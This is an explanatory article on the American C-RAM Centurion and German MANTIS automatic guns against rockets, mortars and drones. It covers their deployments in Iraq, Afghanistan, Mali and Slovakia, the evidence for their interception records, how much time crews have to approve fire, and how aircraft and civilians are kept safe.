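# C-RAM Centurion and MANTIS: automatic guns against rockets and mortars, and human control over them

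## What are C-RAM and MANTIS, and where have they been used?

C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar, is a network of radars, alarms and automatic guns that the United States uses to protect bases from rockets, shells and mortar bombs. Its gun is the Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon that the US Navy carries on warships as a last defence against missiles. The trailer-mounted version is called Centurion (officially the Land-based Phalanx Weapon System), though soldiers often call the gun itself "C-RAM". American forces took the gun to Iraq in 2005 and later to Afghanistan.

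MANTIS (Modular, Automatic and Network-capable Targeting and Interception System) is a German system that does the same job with a larger, 35 mm gun. Germany ordered it in 2009 to protect its camps in Afghanistan but never sent it there. Both systems can fire with very little human input, so they come up in arguments about how much of the decision to fire should be made by a person.

### The threat, and some terms

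Indirect fire means rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs fired at a target the shooter need not see. Kenney (2012), in the US Army newspaper article *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, wrote that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan favoured it because the weapons are mobile and easy to hide, and because soldiers under attack have only seconds to take cover. The launchers could be very crude. At a panel of retired US Army commanders, the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Defensive Fires in Afghanistan* (2021), Colonel David Shank, who ran operations for a C-RAM task force in Iraq, described tubes in the back of a pickup truck and tubes left in a field with a washing machine or dryer timer set to go off in half an hour.

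A timer lets the crew leave before the rocket flies, so the base can't give the usual reply to artillery, which is to shoot back at the crew. It can still sound an alarm so that people take cover, which soldiers call "sense and warn", or try to destroy the round in the air.

Destroying an incoming rocket or mortar round leaves little time to think, so writers on these weapons classify them by what the person does. An engagement is one decision to fire at a target and the firing that follows. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only after a person approves that engagement. A weapon with a human on the loop can select a target and fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects a target and fires, and nobody is able to intervene.

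These labels describe modes of operation, and one weapon can have more than one. Shank said that the trailer-mounted Phalanx could engage targets manually or automatically. Kenney described a human operator certifying the target, which puts the person in the loop. *MANTIS w Luftwaffe* (2012), from the Polish aviation magazine Altair, described MANTIS as operating automatically while operators watch to prevent the guns from shooting down a civil aircraft, which puts the person on the loop.

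### A ship's gun on a trailer

The American system began with an urgent request from commanders in the Middle East. Brigadier General Randall McIntire, who led one of the first C-RAM battalions, said it took 11 months to get from the formal request to the first working equipment. Few weapons programmes move that fast, and this one could because it used mostly existing technology. Tests had already shown that the Phalanx could hit mortar bombs and rockets, and the Army had radars in Iraq that could track incoming fire. A small programme office under Lieutenant Colonel Mike Van Rassen had contractors combine the guns and radars with existing Army command software and put the guns on trailers.

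The guns were the scarce part. Lieutenant General Bob Lennox, who commanded the Army's air defence school at Fort Bliss in Texas, told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance panel that some came straight off ships and others had been on their way to being installed on them. When the panel's host asked why the Army had not chosen Iron Dome, the Israeli missile system, Lennox answered that it was still in development and the Army could not wait.

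StrategyPage, a military news site, has published conflicting accounts of when the first guns arrived in Iraq. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2005) reported in June of that year that two modified guns had gone there to protect the Green Zone, the fortified government and embassy quarter of Baghdad, about a year after a general had demanded such a weapon. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2009) put the first gun's arrival in late 2006 and did not explain the change.

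The earlier date is better supported. It comes from a report written at the time, and Kenney also dates the system's entry into the Army's inventory to 2005. Lennox, who took over the school in the summer of 2005, recalled that others had already sent the first units to Iraq by then. That recollection fits the other two sources but would not settle the matter alone, because Lennox's word was "capability", which might cover radars and alarms as well as guns.

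### Iraq, Afghanistan, and Iraq again

At first the Army and the Navy each ran their own C-RAM sites. Sailors maintained the guns well but struggled to connect with the Army's command and supply systems, while soldiers had trouble maintaining a naval gun. The corps headquarters in Iraq then created joint batteries, in which the senior sailor acted as deputy to an Army captain. McIntire called this the turning point, after which interceptions rose and warnings improved. Nobody on the panel gave figures for the improvement.

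The guns were always in short supply. By May 2009, according to StrategyPage, the US Army had received 22 and Britain ten, at $15 million each. Lennox said that the first guns went to places with many troops under frequent attack, such as the Victory base complex in Baghdad and Balad Air Base. The warning network spread much further than the guns because engineers could link several radars to cover a wide area. McIntire said that a task force of soldiers and sailors, about 400 people in all, covered 17 bases at the same time, but this does not mean that all 17 had guns. At a remote outpost such as Gary Owen, in Diyala province, a young sergeant with seven or eight soldiers did work that the Army normally gives to lieutenants and captains.

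Basra, in the south, shows the effects of this scarcity. After British forces handed over responsibility for the area, militants fired 122 mm rockets at the Americans there every Thursday for five weeks, between eight and ten in the evening, from at least 15 kilometres away. American soldiers died, and the corps commander, General Jacoby, asked for a plan to put guns in Basra. Shank said that a successful engagement followed within 48 hours. This supports the case for the guns, although the attacker had become unusually predictable.

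C-RAM reached Afghanistan later than Iraq. McIntire's staff started surveying sites there while still deployed in Iraq, and Lennox said he was somewhat surprised at how long the move took. In April 2012 Kenney wrote that the system protected bases in Iraq "and now Afghanistan". It was still there in August 2021, when Kabul's airport was the last American position in the country. A Massachusetts National Guard artillery battalion manned the guns at the airport, with 50 to 100 soldiers by Shank's guess. At the end of that month US forces used C-RAM against a rocket aimed at the airport. Shank understood that the crews stayed at their guns until the last five aircraft.

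In July 2026, while the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes, a Centurion C-RAM reportedly fired at drones flying toward the US consulate in Erbil, in northern Iraq. *4,500 כדורים בדקה* (שפיץ, 2026), an article on an Israeli news site, identified the weapon from unnamed reports and footage on Iraqi social media, so the identification is plausible but not certain.

Other reports from that year are even vaguer about the weapon. Xinhua's *4 drones shot down near U.S. consulate in Iraq's Erbil* (2026) cites a Kurdish security source who said that air defences at the consulate shot down four more drones on 21 July, but it does not name the system. An Egyptian newspaper report, فيتو's *العراق* (2026), says the US embassy's defences in Baghdad shot down two drones inside the Green Zone on 27 October, after months of repeated rocket and drone attacks, but does not specify the type of defence.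 Mahmoud's *Loud bang as drone is intercepted in Baghdad* (2026) reported the same day that an unidentified drone had been brought down near the Green Zone. C-RAM may well have shot down these drones, but an embassy can have several kinds of air defence, so these reports should not count towards the gun's record.

### How good is the record?

Two figures circulate about the guns in Iraq: that they shot down 70 to 80 percent of the rounds they faced, and that they made more than 100 interceptions. Both appear in StrategyPage's 2009 report and may be right, but neither has a known official source. StrategyPage cites none, Kenney's Army article gives no rate, and the three retired commanders quoted no figure, though they had good reason to quote a favorable one. StrategyPage also changed its date for the guns' arrival by more than a year without comment.

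Even if they are right, the percentage means less than it seems to, because it covers only rounds fired "within range" of the gun. That range is short, about 2,000 metres according to שפיץ. Each gun also has a defended area, the ground it protects, and does not engage a round that its computer predicts will land outside that area. McIntire had to explain this to officers who wanted to know why a gun had not fired at a round that flew over it.

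If militants fire 100 rounds at a large base, and 40 of them come within a gun's range and head for the area it defends, a 75 percent success rate means the gun destroys 30 and misses ten. The other 60 land elsewhere, and some may hit people. The gun has then destroyed only 30 percent of the rounds fired at the base. StrategyPage does not make clear how it counted rounds that came within range but that the gun deliberately left alone. The percentage also excludes attacks on bases that had no gun.

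StrategyPage reported that the American guns "defeated" 110 rocket and mortar attacks, but the count is ambiguous. An attack can be one mortar bomb or a volley of rockets, and "defeated" might mean that the gun destroyed every round or only some of them. With 22 guns, the count works out to an average of five attacks per gun over roughly four years.

Interceptions also shouldn't be counted as lives saved at anything like one for one, because most rounds fired at a big base hit nobody. StrategyPage wrote in 2005 that shells landing in the Green Zone usually missed people, though they generally damaged something. Riki Ellison, who chairs the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance and hosted the panel, credited the system with saving "thousands and thousands" of lives in Afghanistan. He offered no calculation, and the alliance exists to promote missile defence.

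Better evidence almost certainly exists. Shank said that analysts examined every attack in detail and sent the results to engineers in the United States. Ellison complained that the programme could not advertise its successes for fear of informing the enemy. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it means outsiders have to rely on testimony.

Staff Sergeant Alberto Marcillo told Kenney about waking in a tent in Iraq in 2007 to explosions on the ground, then hearing the Phalanx start up and the explosions move into the air. He was sure the gun had saved lives that night. McIntire remembered a young soldier in a shop queue in Baghdad telling a friend about "Maximus", the gun on the hill, and how it kept her safe. McIntire reflected that even if the gun did not work that day, the soldier was able to do her job. This reassurance is a real benefit that does not depend on the interception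 rate.

Camp Taji, a base in Iraq that housed American and British troops, had no C-RAM when Kata'ib Hezbollah, a militia backed by Iran, attacked it on 11 March 2020. The militia tried to launch 33 rockets. Three misfired, and between a third and a half of the other 30 landed in the camp, killing an American soldier, an American airman and a British medic. General Kenneth McKenzie, the American commander for the region, confirmed this lack of C-RAM and said that the system could protect people from the 107 mm rockets the militia used. Defense News' *Attacks in Iraq underscore need for indirect fire protection capability* (2020) blamed a shortage of the guns and said that bases without them relied on warning and bunkers. McKenzie noted that the Army often used the guns it had to guard Patriot missile batteries.

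Guns might have saved those three people. At least half of the rockets missed the camp and would not have needed an interception, which leaves ten to 15 that would. If the 70 to 80 percent rate had held, two to five of those would still have got through. The rate may not have held, because a volley is harder to stop than a single mortar bomb. The attack on Taji shows that people can die when a camp has only a warning system, but one attack is not enough to tell how much a gun would have reduced the harm.

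### MANTIS, the system that did not go to Afghanistan

Germany faced the same threat at its base in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. In May 2009 the arms company Rheinmetall announced a contract for two complete systems at 110.8 million euros, with an option for a further 20 million, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Germany Orders MANTIS C-RAM Base Defense Systems*. The design came from Skyshield, an air defence gun made by the Swiss firm Oerlikon Contraves, which Rheinmetall had taken over. MANTIS was then called NBS C-RAM, from the German for "close-range protection system". When the project passed to the German air force in January 2011, MANTIS was still due in Kunduz that year.

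MANTIS did not serve in Afghanistan, although accounts of it often say that it did. On 19 July 2012 Fabian Ochsner, a vice-president of Rheinmetall's air defence business, told reporters in Dresden that the system would remain in Germany and "won't go to Afghanistan". He called this a missed chance for the company, according to Shephard Media's *Germany furthers C-RAM system*. A manufacturer has no motive to invent a missed chance to showcase its own product, so this is good evidence that the plan to send MANTIS there had been dropped by that summer.

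The reasons are less well documented. According to Altair's *Skyshield dla Luftwaffe* (2012), the NATO mission was due to end in 2014, and shipping the system out, installing it and bringing it home would have cost too much for the expected benefit. In November, when the air force formally received its first battery at Husum in northern Germany, Altair also cited the risk of losing modern equipment during a short period of use. The following spring, *The current state, problems and future of Germany’s air and missile defence* (2013), from the Polish government-funded research institute OSW, attributed the decision to the shrinking German contingent. No statement of the decision by the German defence ministry or parliament has been found, so these reasons are not officially confirmed.

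Timing is a plausible explanation for the two systems' different histories. The United States used an existing gun for Centurion and had it in Iraq about a year after the request. MANTIS took three years to go from contract to fielding, and by then an end date had been set for the war in Afghanistan, for which it was intended.

In November 2017 Germany sent the radars from one of its two MANTIS systems to Camp Castor in Gao, Mali, where German troops were serving with a United Nations mission. Without its guns, the system could detect incoming fire and warn the camp and the UN site next to it, but could not shoot anything down. According to TurDef's *Germany Strengthens NATO’s eastern flank with MANTIS*, this "sense and warn" service lasted five years.

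In November 2020, Otten, Lucassen and other members of the opposition AfD party in the German parliament criticized the arrangement in *Einsatzbereitschaft des Flugabwehrsystems MANTIS in Mali*. They objected to the government's description of the system as improving protection against such fire, arguing that the protection was only indirect while shells and rockets could still hit the camp. Their objection to the word has some merit, although people who reach a bunker in time are better protected than people who do not. They also asked the government for the arguments for and against sending the guns.

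Fiorenza, in *Slovakia receives MANTIS C-RAM system from Germany*, confirms that MANTIS was deployed only to Mali, and without its guns. It therefore made no combat interceptions under German command, and the only evidence of its performance comes from tests. Altair reported that the tests showed high effectiveness against single mortar bombs and rockets. The manufacturer said that the system could also handle several rounds flying close together, but that the chance of destroying all of them fell as their number rose.

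Germany also talked of buying more systems. Ochsner said in 2012 that the air force had already ordered another two. In 2013, OSW still expected the purchase, but warned that politicians might question equipment built for wars like Afghanistan because Germany was unlikely to fight another soon. Otten and colleagues counted only two systems in 2020, and Germany gave two away in 2023.

Germany gave MANTIS to Slovakia, which borders Ukraine. The two countries signed the agreement on 8 June 2023, according to the Slovak Ministry of Defence's *Slovak and German Ministries of Defence sign gift agreement for MANTIS* (2023). The Bundeswehr's *61 surface to air missile group* notes that the German unit that had run the system stopped operating it that October. On 24 October, Germany handed over 12 guns and five additional surveillance radars, permanently and free of charge. The Slovak Ministry of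 Defence's *MANTIS air defence systems to permanently strengthen the defence of Slovak skies* (2023) gives the system's task as protecting critical infrastructure in eastern Slovakia. More than 100 Slovak personnel had trained on it by then. No report of the Slovak guns firing at a real target has turned up since.

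## What happens between a launch and an interception, and what do people decide?

The US Army runs C-RAM from a room of computer screens that it calls an engagement operations cell. *5-5th ADA Soldiers certify joint C-RAM training* (Meador, 2020) describes a cell crew of one officer, one noncommissioned officer and two junior soldiers. The guns have their own crews. Radars find the round, a computer predicts where it will land, and the gun aims itself. The people in the cell have only seconds to judge whether the round is real and decide whether to shoot at it.

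### Finding the round and checking that it is real

The U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)*, a 2012 handbook entry, lists two kinds of radar for detecting incoming fire: the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar and the larger Firefinder sets, which artillery units use to locate enemy guns. Bagram, the main American air base in Afghanistan, also had infrared cameras, according to The Herald's *Gatling guns protect U.S. Afghan bases from rockets*. StrategyPage (2007) says that when the radars detect a round, the gun turns toward it and prepares to fire at anything that comes within range. This requires no human action. The gun has its own search and tracking radars, so the other radars mainly have to give it a direction.

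Radars sometimes report rounds that do not exist. McIntire told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance panel that the team worked hard to remove early false alarms by getting the different radars to work together. An object is much more likely to be a rocket if two radars covering the same piece of sky both detect it.

Staff Sergeant Daniel Smith, who ran the cell at Baghdad's Victory base complex in 2009, described overlapping radar sectors. Alperin reported in *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond* (2009) that the crew needed confirmation of any incoming mortar round before the gun would fire. The article doesn't specify whether a second radar or a person supplied the confirmation, but probably both did. Smith himself used the radar data to work out each round's type, speed and path, and Kenney later described an operator certifying each target.

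Smith's stated worry was about sending people to shelter for no reason, rather than about the gun. This is sensible even though a false alarm injures nobody, because people who have repeatedly run to a bunker for nothing may stop taking shelter.

### Predicting where it will land

A mortar bomb has no engine, and a rocket's motor burns only at the start of its flight, so gravity and air resistance determine most of the path. The computer fits a curve to several radar positions and extends it forward to the point of impact and backward to the launcher. In *Soldiers Scan Skies for Mortars, Rockets* (2009), from the US military's media service, DVIDS, Staff Sergeant Queston Newell said that crews in southern Iraq knew both points for a round in flight.

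The method works much better against rockets and mortar bombs than against drones, because drones can turn. A member of a C-RAM crew at Al Asad, in western Iraq, told CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, that rockets were the most straightforward threat they could have expected.

The predicted impact point becomes more accurate as the round comes closer, but waiting leaves the gun less time to fire. A one-degree error in the round's computed direction puts the predicted impact point off by about 52 metres when the round has 3,000 metres to go, and by about 17 metres when it has 1,000.

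A gun fires only at rounds headed for its defended area, so if several rockets are heading for ground that one or two guns protect, Shank said, only those guns fire. Shank does not say whether the software or the crew picks the gun, though the software seems likelier because there is so little time. People make the important choice long before the attack, when commanders list what matters most on the base and planners place the guns and their defended areas accordingly.

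Shank did not say why other rounds are left alone, but the reasons can be inferred. An engagement uses hundreds of shells and occupies the gun for several seconds, during which another rocket may arrive. Each burst also poses some risk to aircraft and to people on the ground. And hitting a rocket does not always destroy it. Staff Sergeant Paul Calamayan, a Hawaii National Guardsman at a small base in Uruzgan province, told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that the gun sometimes appeared to knock a rocket off course. Deflecting a rocket headed for an empty field could send it toward people.

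Attackers aimed five rockets at Kabul airport in August 2021. C-RAM destroyed one and three landed outside the airfield, according to Defense Daily. This roughly fits the rule, although a rocket landing outside does not prove that a crew or computer chose to let it pass. The rule also depends on a prediction that can be wrong, and Shank advised anyone within earshot of a warning to take cover regardless.

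### Sounding the alarm

A very junior soldier can set off the base alarm. Private First Class Dustin Clark was on the night shift in southern Iraq in 2009 when the system alerted him to rockets. DVIDS reported that he acquired and tracked them within seconds, sounded the general alarm, and then told the soldiers next to him.

Even a unit with guns could treat warning and interception as separate jobs. DVIDS's *C-RAM system protects deployed service members* describes a battalion with one battery for interception and another for sense and warn.

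Captain Lloyd Sporluck, who commanded a battery at Basra, said people had three to five seconds of warning (Harding, 2010, *Base defense a joint effort*). That is enough time to drop to the floor, but not to reach a bunker across the road.

Warnings were far more common than interceptions. Rider (2008), in *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*, reported more than 1,500 local warnings between July 2005 and the hundredth interception in late March 2008, or about 15 for each round destroyed. The article appeared on the Army's website, so the count of more than 100 interceptions in Iraq has an official source.

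The often-repeated success rate of 70 to 80 percent still lacks a source. The closest is a remark in a U.S. Army (2013) article by Sergeant First Class Kleber Soriano, an instructor at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, where the Army trains C-RAM crews. He put the chance of destroying a mortar round above 80 percent, but it is unclear from the article whether the figure came from tests or combat.

### Who gives permission to fire?

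The best evidence suggests that the senior person on shift in the cell gives the order to fire. Captain Mike Harrison told DVIDS that he served with the first system in 2005 and 2006 as "battle captain", the Army's term for the officer in charge of an operations room during a shift. Calamayan held the equivalent sergeant's post in Afghanistan. Another Hawaii guardsman, Specialist Jaydein Soriano-Manner, operated a gun in Logar province. Neither Harrison nor Calamayan describes giving an order to fire, so their role in that decision is inferred from their jobs.

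In training at Fort Sill in 2014, instructors flew small drones to imitate aircraft on the radar, and C-RAM commanders had to decide whether to shoot at an incoming round with an aircraft nearby. Sergeant First Class Joshua Nardi, one of the instructors, said there was "no by-the-book answer" (Crawley, 2014, *Avenger crew members transition to C-RAM*). Someone on the spot therefore needs the authority to decide, because there is no time to consult a senior officer.

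The Ohio National Guard (2017) gives the fullest sequence from a war zone. Its soldiers at Bagram watched the sky, identified a possible threat, informed the base's emergency operations center, confirmed that the threat was real, and engaged it, all within four to five seconds. The article does not mention the soldiers asking the center for permission. They had carried out 250 practice engagements during three months at Fort Sill. Soriano said that one of the hardest things to teach was communication between the cell and the gun crew.

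The rules of engagement, the orders that state when a crew may fire, are not public. Watts and Bode (2021) surveyed 28 air defence systems in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* and warned that uncertainty about these rules limits what anyone can conclude from a weapon's technical features. For C-RAM, the most important unknown is how much a single permission to fire covered. The same officer at the same screen would be in the loop when approving fire at each rocket separately, but not when approving automatic fire for the next hour.

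### Manual and automatic fire

In automatic fire, the software starts firing the gun once a target meets the conditions that people have set, while in manual fire a person does. The radar and computer aim the gun in both modes because nobody could track a rocket by hand.

Shank's account suggests that manual fire was sometimes faster than automatic fire. He said that as the crews in Iraq gained experience, false alarms fell and soldiers learned which places the enemy tended to fire from. They studied these "named areas of interest" in advance. When a radar reported a launch from one of them, the crew could fire manually without waiting for a second sensor to detect it.

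The crew used their knowledge of the enemy in place of the second radar. A single radar report of a launch is much stronger evidence when it points to a field that militants used recently than when it points to an empty marsh. But a crew expecting a rocket from that field may also accept a false report more readily. Shank did not say how many of these engagements there were or how far false alarms fell, so it is impossible to tell how much time the practice gained or how many mistakes it caused.

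### How much time is there?

A rough calculation shows when the decision has to come. Assume that a rocket flies straight at the gun at a steady 300 metres a second and that the gun's shells average 800 metres a second, though real speeds change during flight. The gun can reach 2,000 metres and fires 75 rounds a second.

The rocket crosses those 2,000 metres in 6.7 seconds. Shank put a standard engagement at 250 to 500 rounds, which take 3.3 to 6.7 seconds to fire, so the longest engagement would last the whole crossing. The shells need 2.5 seconds to fly 2,000 metres, so the gun must start firing when the rocket is still 2,750 metres away to hit it at the edge of the gun's range.

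| Distance of the rocket when firing starts | Distance at which the first shells meet it | Rounds the gun can fire before it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2,750 m | 2,000 m | about 690 |
| 2,000 m | about 1,450 m | 500 |
| 1,400 m | about 1,020 m | 350 |
| 800 m | about 580 m | 200 |

The rocket gets 600 metres closer with every two seconds of delay. If the officer starts considering whether to approve firing when the rocket is 2,000 metres away, and takes four seconds, the gun can fire only 200 rounds, fewer than in the shortest engagement Shank described. The officer therefore has to give approval before the rocket is in range, while the gun is already pointing at it.

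How long the crew has to decide depends on how far away the rocket was launched. A rocket launched from 6,000 metres away takes about 11 seconds to reach the 2,750-metre mark. If the radars need four of those seconds to detect and confirm it (another assumption), the crew has seven seconds to decide. A rocket launched from 4,000 metres away reaches the mark after about four seconds, which leaves the crew no time to decide. The crew must then accept a closer interception, do without the second radar, or have given permission in advance.

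Soldiers report similar times. Specialist Clifton Hawkins, a trainee at Fort Sill, told Crawley that a crew typically has ten seconds to react. If the crew uses four or five of those, as at Bagram, the people outside might then get three to five seconds of warning, as at Basra. The three figures come from different places and years, so they may agree only by chance.

Once the gun is firing, a veto can do much less, because it can only stop the rounds that have not yet been fired. In an exercise that the U.S. Army described in 2013, the gun fired 300 rounds in four seconds. At that rate, someone who notices a mistake and stops the gun after one second prevents 225 of those rounds, but 75 have already been fired. After three seconds, only 75 are left to prevent.

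A veto can also stop the gun from firing at the next round in a volley, though this situation may not arise often. The Hawaii battalion counted more than 100 attacks and over 150 rockets across its seven Afghan bases, or about one and a half rockets per attack.

### Finding the launcher

The radar track also gives the launch point, and people decide separately whether to strike back at it. Shank said the questions after an attack were whether artillery could fire at the launch point and whether an armed aircraft team was close enough to fly over it or attack it. He said that privates and corporals had to respond within seconds. McIntire said that towards the end of the American deployment in Iraq, the response went through Iraqi forces and took longer.

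By then the attackers might have left, or might never have been there if they had used a timer. But the launch point was still useful. Soriano said soldiers could analyse the pattern of attacks and tell a base commander where the threat was. Crews at Shank used the same kind of analysis to learn which launch sites to watch, so even a rocket that got through could help them respond faster to later attacks.

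### The same sequence in MANTIS

With MANTIS, people make their main decision before any particular rocket arrives. According to Watts and Bode, operators in the command post assess and classify what is in the air, then decide whether to activate the system. Once active, it detects and engages targets automatically. The operators can shut it down quickly if it picks a wrong target or the situation changes.

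Watts and Bode based their account of what the operators do on a Bundeswehr web page, which is about as good a source as outsiders can expect. Their descriptions of the automatic operation and rapid shutdown come from a publication of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, which is less direct evidence. The catalogue does not state how long MANTIS may stay active after one decision. If it may stay active for hours, the operators have approved a period of firing without being able to know what the targets will be.

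The Bundeswehr's *New barrels for the new Mantis air defense system* lists several sensor units, an operations and fire control center, and up to six 35 mm guns, each firing up to 1,000 rounds a minute. Altair reported that a system can have up to eight guns but normally has six. The two German systems that went to Slovakia each had six guns, two radars and a command post, according to Janes. Altair added that half of the guns protect the base at any one time, and that the other half take over in three to four seconds if an attack destroys the first.

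MANTIS fires far fewer rounds than Centurion because each shell releases 152 tungsten pellets of 3.3 grams each. A coil at the muzzle sets an electronic timer in the shell as it leaves the gun, and the shell opens about 20 metres before the target. Army Technology gives a burst as 24 rounds, or 3,648 pellets weighing 12 kilograms in total. Other accounts put the burst at 36 rounds, or 5,472 pellets. Rheinmetall offered two types of ammunition, and Altair wrote that the German air force's choice was secret, which might explain the difference.

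Army Technology also gives a response time of 4.5 seconds from detection to firing, and says the radar recognises an incoming round at about three kilometres. The site wrongly says MANTIS served in Afghanistan, so its figures need some caution, but Watts and Bode likewise found a response time of four to five seconds. At 300 metres a second, the same rocket covers 1,350 metres in 4.5 seconds, which leaves 1,650 metres to the gun. A burst of 24 rounds lasts 1.4 seconds. If the shells average 900 metres a second, there is time to fire one burst, check the result and fire a second.

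If waiting for a person to approve the shot adds two seconds, the rocket is 1,050 metres away when the gun opens fire, and the last shells of the first burst meet it at about 460 metres. On these assumptions, MANTIS could still fire one burst if a person had to approve firing at each rocket, but it would not have time for a useful second burst.

A mortar bomb allows much more time. In a Rheinmetall diagram that Altair reproduced, a 120 mm bomb takes about half a minute to fly 3.8 kilometres. If the radar finds it early, more than 20 seconds remain after the response time, and an operator could easily approve the shot. The argument that people are too slow for this work is therefore weak for heavy mortars at long range, though it is strong for rockets fired from nearby.

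An operator can do little to stop a MANTIS burst once it has started. In a 24-round burst, an operator who reacts in one second keeps seven rounds from being fired, and one who takes a second and a half stops none. A 36-round burst lasts 2.2 seconds, so the slower operator would stop 11. To prevent a mistake entirely, an operator has to shut MANTIS down in the four or five seconds before the first burst.

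## How are aircraft and people on the ground kept safe from the guns?

When a Phalanx fires from a warship, the shells that miss usually fall into the sea, but a C-RAM gun fires from inside a crowded base, often with a city beyond the fence, through the low airspace that helicopters and drones use. At Erbil, in northern Iraq, American forces shared their airfield with an international airport. Colonel Scott Desormeaux, who commanded the air base there, said in Kurdistan 24's *Any drone over Erbil Airport will be shot down* (2021) that his worst day would be one when his own side shot down an incoming aircraft with people aboard.

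Soldiers call keeping aircraft and gunfire apart "airspace deconfliction". Most of it has to happen before any rocket is fired, because the crew then has only seconds to act and no time to check which aircraft are nearby.

### What the rules prescribe

Commanders assign aircraft routes, altitudes and times, and restrict who may enter certain zones. Crews can then treat an aircraft that keeps to its route as friendly. The U.S. Army's public manual *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense* calls this procedural identification. The Army prefers positive identification, which means establishing what the particular aircraft is, but units generally combine the two.

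A standing order called the weapons control status then sets when a crew may fire. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on orders from higher command. A commander can apply a status to one block of airspace, such as the approach to a runway.

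A weapons hold would not reliably stop a C-RAM gun from firing, because shooting at a rocket heading for the base counts as self-defence, which takes precedence over the other rules. Blocking the gun from firing in certain directions would be more reliable. Colonel Shank did not mention such blocked sectors when he described C-RAM in Iraq, but a gun beside a runway would very likely need them.

The last orders apply to a single target. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop engaging it. The manual requires crews to divert or destroy missiles already in flight if they can, but crews cannot do this with 20 mm shells.

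The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) and the Army manual divide the authority as follows.

| Decision | Who holds the authority |
|---|---|
| Rules of engagement for the whole theatre | The joint force commander |
| Identification procedures | The area air defence commander and the airspace control authority |
| Weapons control status | Air defence officers at headquarters usually set or recommend it |
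| Permission to fire at an enemy aircraft | Normally a sector air defence commander or someone higher |
| Permission to fire at a drone or cruise missile | The short-range air defence unit itself |
| Halting fire because the unit's own weapon is unsafe | Anyone in the unit |

The firing unit normally has to request permission before it fires at each aircraft, which makes it less likely that a crew will shoot down a friendly one.

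### What crews did in Iraq

First-hand accounts from Iraq cover only part of this scheme. In July 2010 Captain Kristopher Perrin, an officer at Baghdad's Victory base complex, said that the battle captain, the officer on shift, gave the command to fire if the airspace was clear and the track met the known criteria for incoming fire. *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex* (Hiatt, 2010) put the crew's reaction time at three to 30 seconds.

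Crews could check for aircraft partly with the Sentinel, an air defence radar. Shank told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance panel that Sentinel radars were there "to clear airspace". They fed the same network as the radars that track rounds, so the cell could compare a rocket's path with the positions of nearby aircraft.

Other units managed air traffic across the country. Beckham's *First joint airspace conference takes place in Iraq* describes an air defence cell at corps headquarters that worked with an Air Force control centre at Balad and a Marine one at Al Asad. The conference, held several years into the war, was the first of its kind and aimed to improve these procedures. DVIDS's *Innovative Use of a HIDACZ in Combat* reports that radio calls from aircraft overwhelmed the brigade's operations centre at Warhorse, a base near Baqubah, before a team of air traffic controllers took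 over. The team kept aircraft clear of outgoing artillery, which is similar to keeping them clear of C-RAM fire but happens more slowly.

Erbil is the best-documented case. Desormeaux's unit agreed procedures with the airport's staff and the Asayish, the Kurdish security service, for diverting aircraft with people aboard quickly enough for the gun to fire. He said on 24 August 2021 that the process had "worked flawlessly". But according to Global Comment (2021), the airport's air defences seem not to have fired at an attack until 11 September. If so, his assessment covered diversions and drills, but no firing at a real attack. C-RAM shot down at least one of the two drones that attacked on 11 September, and nobody was hurt.

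Caution may also have led to deaths at Erbil. In February 2021 militants fired rockets at the airport, killing a contractor on the base and injuring civilians in the city, and C-RAM did not fire. Global Comment suggests that its operators may have feared hitting the high-rise buildings next to the airport. This is a guess. The rockets may instead have passed outside the gun's range, or the crew may have had too little warning.

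The simplest measure is to stop flying. On 21 July 2026 the director of Erbil's airport suspended flights during a wave of drone attacks and resumed them shortly afterwards, Xinhua reported. An airport can suspend flights for an hour, but doing so every day for months would make it much less useful.

### Shells that destroy themselves, and what still falls

The Navy's Phalanx fires solid darts 12.75 mm wide, made of very dense metal so that they keep their speed on the way to a missile. The first darts were depleted uranium, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing. A dart that misses stays intact until it lands, which would be unacceptable over a city like Baghdad.

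The land gun therefore fires a high-explosive shell, which Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM proves counter-drone role against Iranian drone attack* identifies as the M940. A tracer compound burns during flight and makes the shell's path visible. When the tracer burns out, it sets off the explosive, so a shell that has missed breaks up in the air. According to Shank, senior leaders always asked what happened when the rounds hit the ground, and the answer was that they self-destruct.

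A shell that blows up still comes down as fragments. If each shell weighs about 100 grams, a burst of 300 puts about 30 kilograms of material into the air, most of which lands as small pieces. Some shells will also fail to explode. The failure rate is not public, but even a rate of one in a hundred would mean about three live shells falling from that burst. MANTIS's tungsten pellets contain no explosive, and those that miss fall to the ground.

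Self-destruction also doesn't protect anything in the gun's path at short range. A shell that can reach a target at 2,000 metres is still live when it passes a tower block or a helicopter at 1,000 metres, so the high-rises at Erbil would be a concern even with the safer ammunition.

An intercepted target also falls to the ground, sometimes with its warhead intact. In July 2026 an American service member died in northern Iraq during a controlled detonation of unexploded ordnance from a downed Iranian drone. Most reported harm is much less serious. Shafaq News' *US-led Coalition shoots down two drones over Iraqi Kurdistan* (2026) described minor damage from debris on 14 March, and Shafaq News' *Global Coalition downs drone near Erbil International Airport* (2026) reported limited damage in an open area at the end of the month. Neither incident caused casualties. Airwars recorded that, after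 a militia launched a swarm at the airport base, a drone crashed into a residential building in Erbil and set it on fire without injuring anyone. Air defences may have brought the drone down, or it may have missed its target without being hit.

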